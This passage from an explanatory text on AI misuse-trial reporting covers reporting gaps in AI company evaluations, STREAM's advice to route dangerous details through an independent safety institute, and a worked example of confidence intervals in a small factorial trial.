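- how they tried to stop people from breaking the rules
- what the trial had enough people to show

Much of this is missing from published results. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees asked of AI companies' reports, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Some details of misuse trials are too dangerous to publish. STREAM's general advice is to give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and to print a statement from that body in the report.

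The last item on the list matters most for a small factorial trial. If the insurance company tested 196 handlers and got the scores in the example, it could report that AI raised scores by 8 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14. It would also have to report that the guide might have reduced AI's benefit by as much as 15 points or increased it by as much as 7.
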